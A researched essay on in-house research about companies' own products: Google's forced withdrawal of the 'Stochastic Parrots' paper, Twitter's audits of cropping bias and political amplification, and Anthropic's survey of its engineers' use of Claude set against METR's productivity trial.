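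Four staff researchers, including Mitchell, told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with studies of potential harms. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. The three known requests are few by comparison, but Reuters learned of them from internal correspondence and people inside the company, so three is a minimum and nobody outside Google knows the total.

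### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two of the company's responsible AI teams attended, but nobody invited Gebru's. That month she asked Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of these models. Bender hadn't, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team, so five of the seven authors worked at Google.

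In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues ask whether language models can be too big and describe four kinds of drawbacks.

The first section on risks concerns energy and money. The authors cite an estimate that developing a language model by one method emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argue that wealthy organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change does the most harm to poor and marginalised people.

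"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a model trained on text from the web learns mostly from the people who write there. GPT-2's data, for example, came from pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, where 67% of American users were men. Attempts to clean the data can make the imbalance worse. Developers of one dataset removed every page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex, and so probably also removed pages written by and for gay and transgender people. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as one can document.

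"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that research was being misdirected toward beating language tests with ever larger models, although high scores didn't show that the models understood anything. The last group of risks comes from readers, who tend to find meaning in fluent text. The paper uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". It warns that people could trust such text, that it could spread prejudice, and that extremists could produce it in bulk.

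"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about large language models in general, including Google's, and not about Google's staff. Bender and colleagues built their argument on published research and conducted no interviews or new experiments. Their table of recent models includes systems from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google's BERT appeared more than a dozen times in the draft, which also discussed OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper counts as an insider study only because five of its authors worked at Google, which owned some of the systems it covers.

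Outsiders could therefore have written the paper without help from inside Google. The company had no obvious trade secret to protect, so its objections had to concern the paper's quality, its tone, or Google's association with it. But Google did have a commercial interest in the subject, because one of these models was powering parts of its search results by December 2020 (Fortune, 2020).

### The order to withdraw the paper

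Gebru told Dean about the paper in the autumn, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also informed Google's communications department. Simonite writes that the authors submitted the paper to the FAccT conference after it passed Google's internal review.

In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, called her into a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and those of several team members from it. She gave Gebru until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, and was vague about what was wrong with the paper.

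Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections and told him to read it aloud to her but not send it. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes and recollection, the document contained no specific edits. The objections were that the authors treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and that Google had "engineered" all its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems they described. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how the authors might revise the paper.

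On Tuesday 1 December she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google disclosed to her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope.

Gebru also emailed an internal list for women at Google Brain, the AI lab her team belonged to. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the message in full. In it, she told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results. She asked whether they had ever heard of someone getting feedback on a paper through a "privileged and confidential document", and accused the company of silencing marginalised people.

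Kacholia rejected the offer the next day. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

Dean gave the company's version in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper, but the authors shared theirs only a day before the conference deadline, and it was approved and submitted before reviewers had responded. In his account, a team from several departments later read it and decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". For example, he wrote, the authors had disregarded newer research showing that models could be much more efficient and hadn't taken account of recent work on reducing bias. He also wrote that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone consulted and had resigned when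 she didn't get them.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides say that Google approved the paper and later asked the authors to withdraw it. By then the paper had gone to the conference. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told public relations and policy staff about the project two months earlier. This is consistent with Dean's account, because staff could have known about the project without having the manuscript for two weeks. The authors may well have missed the deadline for review.

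The complaint about quality is harder to accept as a reason for withdrawal. A draft that Bender supplied to the press had 128 references, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The authors mentioned work on making models smaller and cheaper and on measuring bias, but argued that this work wasn't enough. Dean asked about reducing bias rather than measuring it, so he may have had real omissions in mind. But authors can fix an omission by adding a citation, and Bender said she was open to suggestions.

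Nicolas Le Roux, another Google AI researcher, wrote that the company's reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". FAccT's reviewers later accepted the paper, so it at least met an academic standard.

Google's alternative demand, that the employees' names be removed, would have left every omission in the paper. Although a company can reasonably refuse to put its name on work it considers poor, the choice Google offered suggests that it cared at least as much about its association with the paper as about any errors in it.

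Nobody has established who made the decision or why. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected rivalry with responsible AI teams that had closer ties to Google's products. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. Google said it kept the feedback from her because managers feared she would spread it around the company. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

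### Two departures

Gebru announced that Google had fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned. The dispute arises from emails in which she named conditions for staying and proposed to leave at a later date if Google didn't meet them. Google refused the conditions, made her departure immediate and called it a resignation. She later clarified that nobody had explicitly told her she was fired, according to CNN Business' *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*.

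The order to withdraw the paper is stronger evidence about control over publication than Gebru's departure, because the order concerned only the paper. In explaining the departure, Kacholia also cited Gebru's message to the internal list, and Gebru had clashed with managers for two years over how Google treated women and Black employees. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed an open letter supporting her.

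Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, believed that discrimination had contributed to Gebru's removal. According to sources inside Google, she wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents that might prove it. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, less than three months after Gebru's removal. It accused her of several violations of its conduct and security rules, including taking confidential documents out of the company, but didn't cite the paper as a reason. Mitchell said that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

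### What the authors published in 2021

A version of the paper appeared online in January 2021, and the authors presented it at FAccT in March. It lists Bender, Gebru, the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major, and Mitchell, who appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Mitchell said through a lawyer that her name was removed after an order from the company. Gebru no longer worked at Google, so she could use her own name.

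The authors explain in the acknowledgments that seven people did the work and that "some were required by their employer to remove their names". Bender (2021) named all seven in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk that September. The three missing from the author list were Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, who appear in the published acknowledgments among the people thanked for comments and discussion. A reader in March 2021 would have known that some authors were missing but would have thought these three had only given feedback.

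Press quotations from the draft allow a partial comparison with the published text. The central question and the appeal to prioritise energy efficiency are essentially the same in both, but a few claims became milder. The draft called any method that relies on datasets too large to document "inherently risky"; the published version warns of "documentation debt", meaning undocumented data that is now too large to document. The draft also said, as quoted by VentureBeat, that most language technology is built "first and foremost" for the most privileged people. The published version drops those words and concedes that some of it is "genuinely designed to benefit marginalized communities".

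These look like typical revisions after peer review, and nothing connects them to Google. The authors also added newer material, including a Google model from 2021, and the reference list grew from 128 entries to 158. Google's order changed the list of authors much more than the argument.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" still included the estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it was published. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean criticised the use of environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when better figures existed, probably meaning this estimate. Gebru defended the citation and said that many of Google's peers had cited the same source. If Dean was right, a reviewer had good reason to insist on a correction, but that would have been a much smaller request than the one Google made.

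### How Google changed its review

In February 2021, Dean ended Google's internal inquiry into Gebru's exit with a memo promising that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures and that the company would clarify how it handles "sensitive" research. In a recording of a staff meeting heard by Reuters, he conceded that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that they had to get comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

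Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said teams were trying out a questionnaire that would assess a project's risks and help its authors through the review. Google planned to introduce it everywhere by the end of June, and Johnson said most papers would need no extra vetting. Google also put ten teams working on ethics, fairness and accessibility under one executive, Marian Croak.

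Dean also promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's goals and priorities. A Google source later told Simonite this meant that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other experts inside the company. Gebru, however, had asked to know who had judged her paper and on what grounds. Clearer rules might have partly met that request, but more input from product teams gives a say to people whose products the research may criticise.

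The public record of these reforms is mostly plans. Simonite's article appeared in June 2021, before the deadline for the questionnaire, and doesn't show whether the questionnaire made approval easier. Google Brain later became part of Google DeepMind, which has since reportedly tightened its publication rules.

None of the changes described in these accounts would have let readers know when reviewers had altered a paper. To address this, some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed in April 2021 that industry researchers disclose who vetted their work and how.

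## Twitter publishes unfavourable audits of its own algorithms, 2021

Six months after those editors made their proposal, researchers at Twitter published a study of how the company's algorithm treated political parties. Much as the editors had proposed, the study listed the company teams that had reviewed the manuscript, what each team checked and when the review began. In May 2021 Twitter had already published an audit that found racial and gender bias in how it cropped pictures. The company announced both results on its own blog.

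### How Twitter cropped pictures

In 2018, Twitter started cropping pictures with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first, to make previews more uniform in size. According to *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the software laid a grid over the picture, and the model, trained on records of people's eye movements, scored each point. The software then trimmed the width or the height to keep the highest-scoring point in view. If the scores on the left and right halves nearly matched, it cropped around the centre instead.

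In September 2020 the doctoral student Colin Madland tweeted that Twitter's cropping algorithm favoured his face. Three days later Kyra Yee, a research engineer on Twitter's machine learning ethics team, woke to many messages from colleagues, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). Other users were posting pictures in which the crop kept a light-skinned person and cut out a dark-skinned one. Some also complained that it showed women's bodies and cut off their heads.

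Twitter replied in October with *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. The company wrote that its tests so far had found no racial or gender bias, but that it should have anticipated the risk when it designed the feature. It promised to test more rigorously and to share what it found.

The earlier tests had compared each pair of demographic groups 200 times, which is too few to detect a moderate bias. The margin of error on 200 random comparisons is about seven percentage points either way, so a model that chose white faces 54% of the time would usually have passed.

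### What the cropping audit found

Yee and her co-authors, all Twitter employees, collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. They used its ethnicity and gender labels to form four groups: 621 pictures of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. They then drew one picture at random from each of two groups, joined them side by side and recorded which one contained the point the model scored highest. They did this 10,000 times for each of the six pairs of groups. An unbiased model would have picked each group about half the time.

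| Comparison | Group the model favoured | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

Twitter announced the results in a blog post, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), which gave them as distances from 50%. It reported an "8% difference from demographic parity" in favour of women. Readers could easily mistake this for the gap between women and men, which was 16 points. The post also left out the comparison between white women and Black men, where the bias was larger than in any of the four comparisons it listed. The omitted comparison was in the paper, which the post linked to.

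The paper gives a margin of error of one point, but this covers only chance in drawing photographs from one collection. The researchers reused the 213 pictures of white women thousands of times, and celebrity portraits may not resemble what people post on Twitter. The audit is good evidence that the model was biased on these pictures, but weaker evidence of how biased it was in daily use.

The researchers also did not establish the cause. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the model favoured Black men over white men, and it favoured white women over Black women by a smaller margin. The gender gap remained. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, so contrast may explain the racial gap. An informal experiment by a Twitter user, with 92 trials on plain white backgrounds, had found a preference for Black faces.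 Yee and colleagues call their explanation speculative. They did not examine whether the eye-movement data were biased.

The researchers found little support for the complaint that the model cropped pictures to focus on women's bodies. It cropped away from the head in at most three of the 100 pictures of each gender, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt. They describe this check as preliminary, and a sample this small could easily miss a rare fault that millions of users would notice.

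Yee and colleagues nevertheless recommended that Twitter give up saliency-based cropping. They pointed out that when software always picks the highest-scoring point, a tiny difference in scores determines who stays in the picture, and everyone who uploads that picture gets the same crop. They named this effect "argmax bias". They also argued that even a perfectly balanced model would keep users from choosing how to present themselves, and couldn't account for what a crop would mean in context. Cutting one of two people out of a photograph means something different if they are captioned as criminals than if they are captioned as software engineers.

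Twitter was already dropping automatic cropping when it published the audit in May 2021. It had publicly promised in October 2020 to rely on cropping less, and in March 2021 it began testing a display that showed photographs of standard shapes in full. It launched this display for everyone in May. Gizmodo (2022) later wrote that the company stopped automatic cropping after its researchers found evidence of racial bias. The researchers may well have influenced the final decision, but Twitter made that first promise before they collected their photographs in November 2020.

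### Outsiders test the cropping code

People outside Twitter could test the cropping by posting pictures, as the user who ran 92 trials had done, but this was slow and showed only the final crop, not the scores behind it. The employees could run the model tens of thousands of times. Twitter then published their code, with instructions for rebuilding the set of photographs, so outsiders could do the same.

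In the summer of 2021 the company paid outsiders to look for further biases in the model. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* describes the winning entries. The top entry showed that the model preferred faces that were slim, young, smooth-skinned, light or warm in colour and stereotypically feminine. Others found that it disfavoured people with white or grey hair and preferred English to Arabic script. Of these, the employees' audit had tested only skin colour and gender, so releasing the code led to new findings as well as letting others check the old ones.

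When Twitter first promised to publish the code, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the Berlin-based organisation AlgorithmWatch told DW that this would achieve little, because the algorithm's behaviour also depends on its training data. The competition showed that outsiders could learn a good deal without that data, but he was right that it mattered. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside study of several companies' cropping systems, notes that Twitter's researchers described the model as trained on three public datasets, while a company blog post also mentioned "some third-party saliency data".

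### Which politicians the timeline amplified

The other audit examined the home timeline, the stream of tweets that users see when they open Twitter. Until 2016, the timeline showed tweets from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Twitter then began ranking tweets with models that predicted whether the user would like, share or reply to them, and added some from accounts the user didn't follow.

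When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the old one as a baseline for judging and improving the ranking. The experiment was still running four years later. Huszár, Belli and colleagues used it to study whether ranking helped some political groups more than others, in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). They compared the control group with a treatment group of 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. The control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Five of the six authors had worked on the study as Twitter employees, and the sixth, Moritz Hardt of the University of California, Berkeley, was a paid consultant to the company. The scientific journal PNAS published the study in 2022.

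The researchers counted a person as having seen a tweet if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of tweets, such as all those by one party's legislators, they counted how many people in each group saw at least one of them on a given day. If T is the number in the treatment group and C the number in the control group, then

amplification = ((T + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

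The treatment group is four times as large as the control group, so the formula multiplies C by four. The added 1 and 4 prevent division by zero when nobody in the control group has seen the tweets. Suppose 1,000 people in the control group and 6,000 in the treatment group see a party's tweets on one day. Equal exposure would have meant 4,000 in the treatment group. The formula gives 6,001 / 4,004 − 1, so people with the ranked timeline were about 50% more likely to see a tweet from the party. A result of 0% means that ranking made no difference.

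Huszár and colleagues applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party, in some cases by more than 200%. It amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left in every country except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, with amplification of 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

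Leaving out government ministers and senior opposition figures in Britain and Canada hardly changed the result. Ranking did not consistently help governing parties either. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones in the same country, contrary to a common belief about social media.

When the researchers looked at politicians individually, however, they found no significant association between a politician's party and that politician's amplification. Parties can still differ as groups because a party's reach counts each reader only once. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and without ranking, the same 100 people see both politicians in a party. Ranking doubles each politician's audience to 200. If both members of one party reach the same 200 people, that party's audience also doubles, but if the two members of the other reach separate sets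 of 200, its audience quadruples. The study therefore doesn't show that a typical right-wing politician got more help than a typical left-wing one.

The result for American news outlets is less certain. Huszár and colleagues used two organisations' ratings of political bias. With AllSides' ratings, ranking amplified strongly right-leaning sources slightly more than strongly left-leaning ones. With Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the main difference was that ranking amplified strongly left-leaning sources less than the rest. The two organisations disagree most about outlets on the left, and the researchers don't endorse either.

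Twitter assigned people to the two groups at random, but the ranking algorithm still indirectly affects what the control group sees, because people in that group follow people who have ranked timelines and see what they retweet. The researchers expect this to make the two groups more alike, so the true effects are probably larger than the ones they measured.

### The question of cause

Huszár and colleagues showed that the ranked timeline amplified some parties more than others, but did not establish why. They suggested that parties' different strategies on Twitter might be part of the reason. The day Twitter announced the results, Rumman Chowdhury, who led its ethics team, publicly asked whether the cause was unintended bias in the model, what and how people tweet, or both (SiliconANGLE, *Twitter research reveals its algorithm prefers right-leaning content*, 2021). She said an analysis of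 the causes would come next.

Within a week, outside researchers proposed an explanation in The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021). They had found that conservative politicians were more often "ratioed", meaning they drew far more replies than likes, usually a sign of ridicule or anger. The ranking models predicted replies as well as likes, so mockery could have led them to show a tweet to more people. This is plausible, but only evidence from inside the ranking system could show how much of the gap it explains.

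Twitter wrote that amplification is a problem if it comes from how the company built the algorithm rather than from how people interact with it. I don't think these two causes are easy to separate.

If angry replies spread conservative tweets, the causes are both the users' behaviour and the engineers' decision to have the models predict replies.

### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside Twitter could have done the amplification study, because it needed both a random group of users who had never had a ranked timeline and records of which tweets appeared on whose screens. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, an outside academic study of tweets from 2007 to 2019, could count reactions to politicians' tweets but not views, so it couldn't show whether a tweet got more reactions because people liked it more or because more people saw it.

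Huszár and colleagues offered data on request to anyone who signed up for a Twitter developer account and accepted its terms. The files contained amplification figures for each party, daily audience counts for 150 news outlets, the list of legislators' accounts and code to redraw the main charts. Outsiders could use them to check the classification of politicians and repeat the last steps of the analysis, but not to check whether Twitter had counted the views correctly, because the company withheld the underlying records to protect users' privacy.

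Twitter acknowledged this gap, and its ethics team tried to close it by arranging a partnership with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse private data without revealing it. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* called the amplification study a perfect example of the research that these methods could support.

### Why Twitter allowed publication

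Twitter published the cropping audit largely because of public complaints. Thousands of people could see the crops for themselves, and before it knew the results, Twitter had promised to share them.

Researchers had the idea for the amplification study in November 2019, and Twitter gave them staff time for it that December. They had already taken a manuscript through internal review by April 2021, when, as DIGIT reported, Twitter promised to publish an analysis of political recommendations in seven countries. The company therefore probably knew the findings when it made the promise.

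The authors' account of that pre-publication review is unusually detailed. Representatives of four teams had to approve the paper:

- **Public policy** considered its likely effect on policy.
- **Investor relations** checked that it complied with rules on releasing financially important information.
- **Intellectual property lawyers** looked for company secrets and unlicensed data.
- **Communications** checked its terminology and planned announcements, but had no authority to suggest changes to the findings or their presentation.

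Two technical reviewers nominated by the authors also commented. The review began on 27 August 2020, and by 25 September a journal editor was sharing the manuscript in a preliminary enquiry. The authors say no reviewer asked for a change. Colleagues had improved the study earlier, when the policy team objected to its focus on the United States and Britain and several teams asked for a second set of media ratings.

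Twitter could still have refused permission, although the researchers knew of no case in which it had. No outsider has confirmed their account of their employer, but it is specific enough for a former colleague to contradict. It also differs sharply from what happened at Google, where managers ordered the withdrawal of a paper that November. The researchers don't explain why their results took another 13 months to become public, but journal review could account for the delay.

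Management support is harder to document from outside. Chowdhury joined Twitter in early 2021, when it hired her start-up's team. In Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021), she said that her team met regularly with some of the company's most senior people, and that Twitter's response to the cropping complaints had impressed her before she arrived. She was speaking about her employer at the time, but Twitter's actions support her account. It published the code, paid outsiders to find more faults and changed the product.

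The ethics team clearly mattered to the cropping audit, since two of the three authors belonged to it. The team's influence can't be why Twitter approved the amplification study, because another research group had taken that study on and it passed review before Chowdhury joined. Her team's role was to present the results and promise the follow-up.

The findings may also have been easier to publish than they seem. Conservatives had long accused Twitter of suppressing them, and the study suggested the opposite. Platformer remarked that nothing in the results would prompt a full congressional investigation, and that Twitter was much smaller than Google or Facebook. It's reasonable to suspect that executives reasoned the same way, but no published account shows that they did.

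### The new owner dismisses the team

Platformer warned in November 2021 that teams like Chowdhury's can disappear in a budget cut or a reorganisation. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, and about a week later the company began laying off roughly half of its 7,500 employees. Kristian Lum, a member of the ethics team (META), wrote that "the entire META team minus one" had lost their jobs. The remaining member left later in November, according to Syme's *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*, a summary of Wired's interviews with six former employees.

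Some of the team had expected to lose their jobs after the takeover, and with them the chance to publish. Three weeks before it, they released a paper on bias in content moderation through an open-access service to avoid waiting for peer review. Several more papers followed around the time of the sale. "We knew we needed to do this before the acquisition closed," one former employee told Wired.

There's no evidence that Musk dismissed them because of what they had published. The company was cutting costs everywhere and also closed its human rights team. The published papers stayed public, but whatever the motive, the dismissals removed the group that had promised to find the cause of the political gap and the group behind the OpenMined partnership. The offer of data was also vulnerable, because researchers had to request it through the authors' Twitter email addresses.

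### Outside research since the takeover

Academics had relied on Twitter because it was more open than its competitors. When the layoffs began, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out that Meta, YouTube and TikTok shared very little data by comparison. In 2023 Twitter, which Musk renamed X that July, started charging researchers for its API, the service their software used to collect tweets. Akin Unver, a computational social scientist at Ozyegin University in Turkey, told Research Professional News that the changes had ruined entire doctoral theses and research programmes, and that even the paid service left out chunks of data.

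For *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, researchers got around this by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which tweets appeared on their screens. The researchers adapted Huszár's formula to compare how often the timeline showed tweets from some of the accounts a volunteer followed with how often it showed tweets from all of them.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared volunteers' ranked timelines with chronological ones and asked the volunteers about the tweets. Ranking favoured partisan tweets, especially angry ones, and made people feel worse about their political opponents. The 2023 preprint also reports that ranking amplified Musk's own account far more than any other. During the study, the news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which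 Musk denied. The volunteers' timelines are consistent with the allegation but can't show what caused the amplification.

The outsiders learned things that Twitter's employees had not reported, including how the ranked tweets made people feel. But volunteers are not a random sample of users, and people switched to a chronological timeline for a study are not equivalent to people who have never had a ranked one.

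After a fatal attack on children in Southport, England, in 2024, false and inflammatory posts about the attacker spread widely. Amnesty International (2025) studied X's policies and design and concluded that a system built to maximise engagement had helped those posts spread faster than corrections. Testing that conclusion with Huszár's method would require X's viewing records and a control group like the one Twitter set up in 2016.

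## Anthropic surveys its own engineers, 2025

In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, studied how much Claude had changed the work of the company's own engineers. This was harder to measure than the pictures and tweets that Twitter's researchers could count. Much of the evidence is what employees told their employer about a product it sells.

Huang, Seethor and colleagues (2025) published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of employees working with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software. Outside researchers can survey engineers at other companies, but only Anthropic had access to these transcripts.

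### What the engineers reported

The researchers asked about the present and about 12 months earlier. On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude for about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%.

Respondents said they spent slightly less time on most kinds of task but produced considerably more, so most of the reported gain came from higher output. Some spent longer on a task when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work to Claude.

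They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done, such as exploratory projects and useful but inessential tools. This could account for much of the productivity gain. If all these percentages refer to shares of output, and Claude was used for 60% of the work, then about 16% of everything the engineers produced was extra. With output at 150% of its old level, that comes to 24 points, nearly half of the 50-point gain. The gain would be worth much less if the extra work was mostly dashboards that nobody needed.

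In the interviews, engineers said they could now work outside their specialities, but some feared losing the deep knowledge they used to pick up by solving problems themselves. Huang and colleagues point out that people need coding skill to check Claude's work, and that relying on Claude may erode this skill. Engineers also asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, and some senior staff noticed that juniors came to them less often. Several engineers were optimistic about the next few years but expected AI to eventually make their jobs unnecessary.

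These worries make the study more than an advertisement, but they don't prove that staff spoke freely. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "an oncoming white collar bloodbath", so an Anthropic engineer who worries about jobs is agreeing with him. The engineers who said that Claude had slowed them down were probably taking a slightly bigger risk.

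### What the transcripts add

The transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory or frankness. In February 2025, Claude Code typically took about 10 actions in a row without human input. By August it took about 21, and people intervened about a third less often. The share of its use that went to building new features rose from 14% to 37%. These changes support the engineers' claim that they were handing over larger pieces of work.

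The transcripts don't support the 50% figure, because they can't show how long the engineers would have taken without Claude. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their sampling shows changes in the mix of tasks but not in the total amount of work.

Another Anthropic figure seemed to support the survey. The number of pull requests merged per engineer per day rose by 67% as its engineers adopted Claude Code. A merged pull request is a proposed change to shared software that has been accepted. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, classes this figure as a measure of output volume rather than productivity. Engineers who split the same work into smaller changes will merge more pull requests.

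Chen and Stratton studied records of 300 million work events at 718 companies and found that AI tools increased coding productivity but increased software output by less. When companies adopted AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, employees took longer to review their colleagues' code and sent more of it back for revision.

### How the design could bias the answers

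Huang and colleagues list several weaknesses in an appendix on limitations, and they are fairly open about the ones that concern their respondents.

| Weakness | Do the authors admit it? | Likely effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| The questionnaire asks for the respondent's name | Yes | Raises reported use and productivity |
| Respondents had to remember the previous year | Yes | Could raise or lower the apparent growth |
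| The researchers recruited through internal channels | Yes | Probably raises use and productivity |
| The employer sells the product | Only as a reason why staff might answer favourably | Raises the answers, and affects which results the company wants to publish |

The researchers write that participants, who were not anonymous and all worked for Anthropic, may have felt inclined to speak well of Claude, and they recommend anonymous surveys in future. Employers can run these without much difficulty. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes an anonymous survey at another company, in which employees reported how many hours each AI tool had saved them in the past week and could enter a negative number if it had slowed them down.

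Making the survey anonymous would fix only the answers that people skew on purpose. Many people who choose to work on Claude presumably believe in it and would give the same high estimate on an anonymous form. The Microsoft interviewees who criticised their leaders to colleagues were frank, but frankness doesn't help here because a frank engineer can still be wrong about how much time a tool saves.

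Posts in internal Slack channels brought in 68 responses. The researchers also picked 20 teams and messaged 207 people directly, of whom 64 (31%) replied. They then interviewed the first 53 people to respond. They note in the appendix that people with strong opinions for or against Claude may have been more likely to answer. Anthropic makes Claude, so its staff probably include more enthusiasts than critics, and any net bias is likely to be in Claude's favour. Comparing the answers of the Slack volunteers with those of the people contacted directly would give some idea of its size.

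Errors of memory affect the reported growth more than the present figures. Respondents who believe that AI has improved quickly may underestimate how much it helped them a year ago, which would exaggerate the growth. Others may hardly remember working without it and assume their habits then were similar to their habits now, which would understate the growth. Company records of how often each person used Claude in August 2024 could have settled how much they used it then, but not how it affected their productivity.

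Huang and colleagues acknowledge that engineers at an AI company have early access to good tools and relatively secure careers, so their experience may not carry over to other workplaces. They don't list Anthropic's commercial interest as a limitation. The company makes money from Claude Code and benefits if customers believe it raises output by half, and employees who own shares benefit too. This interest could have affected both the engineers' answers and the decision to publish. Readers can't know whether Anthropic would have published the study if it had found an average gain of 5%.

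### Felt speed and measured speed

The best evidence that engineers misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised controlled trial with 16 developers. Each developer listed real tasks from a software project on which they had worked for years, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks in all. The effect of AI was

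S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. After the trial, they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the measured result was a 19% increase.

These developers timed their own work, so even the measured result rests partly on self-reports, although the researchers could check these against screen recordings. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how long the same work would have taken under the other condition, a kind of guess that Anthropic's engineers also had to make.

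An error of that size would almost exactly cancel Anthropic's reported gain. An engineer who is 50% more productive needs two-thirds of the time for the same work. METR's developers took about 1.5 times as long as they believed, and multiplying two-thirds by 1.5 gives the time the work would have taken without the gain.

It would be a mistake to apply this correction literally, because the two studies also differed in their people, projects and models. METR's developers knew their large, old projects extremely well, and fewer than half of them had used the main AI tool before. They worked mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic's staff had newer models by August 2025. *Vibe Coding* leaves out these differences when it attributes the gap between the studies to "measurement method alone".

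Huang and colleagues mention METR's trial in a footnote. They argue that the conditions that slowed its developers, such as complex projects that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, resemble the work that Anthropic's engineers keep for themselves. Anthropic's higher figure might therefore reflect its engineers' skill in choosing what to give to AI. That may be part of the explanation, but METR's developers could also work without AI when they thought it wouldn't help. In the recorded sessions, they used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. Showing that Anthropic's engineers chose better would require timing their work.

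The slowdown is less certain than the developers' misjudgement of it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the averaging method. With a method suited to so few developers, the range of plausible values for the 19% estimate ran from practically no effect to a slowdown of about 42%. AI could also have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks, given the data. But even at the favourable end of the slowdown range, AI would have saved almost no time, and the developers still believed it had saved 20%.

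METR began a second trial in August 2025, the same month as Anthropic's survey. This time AI appeared to help. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use it, and new recruits took 4% less. An 18% time saving means finishing about 22% more tasks in an hour, which is less than half the gain Anthropic's engineers reported.

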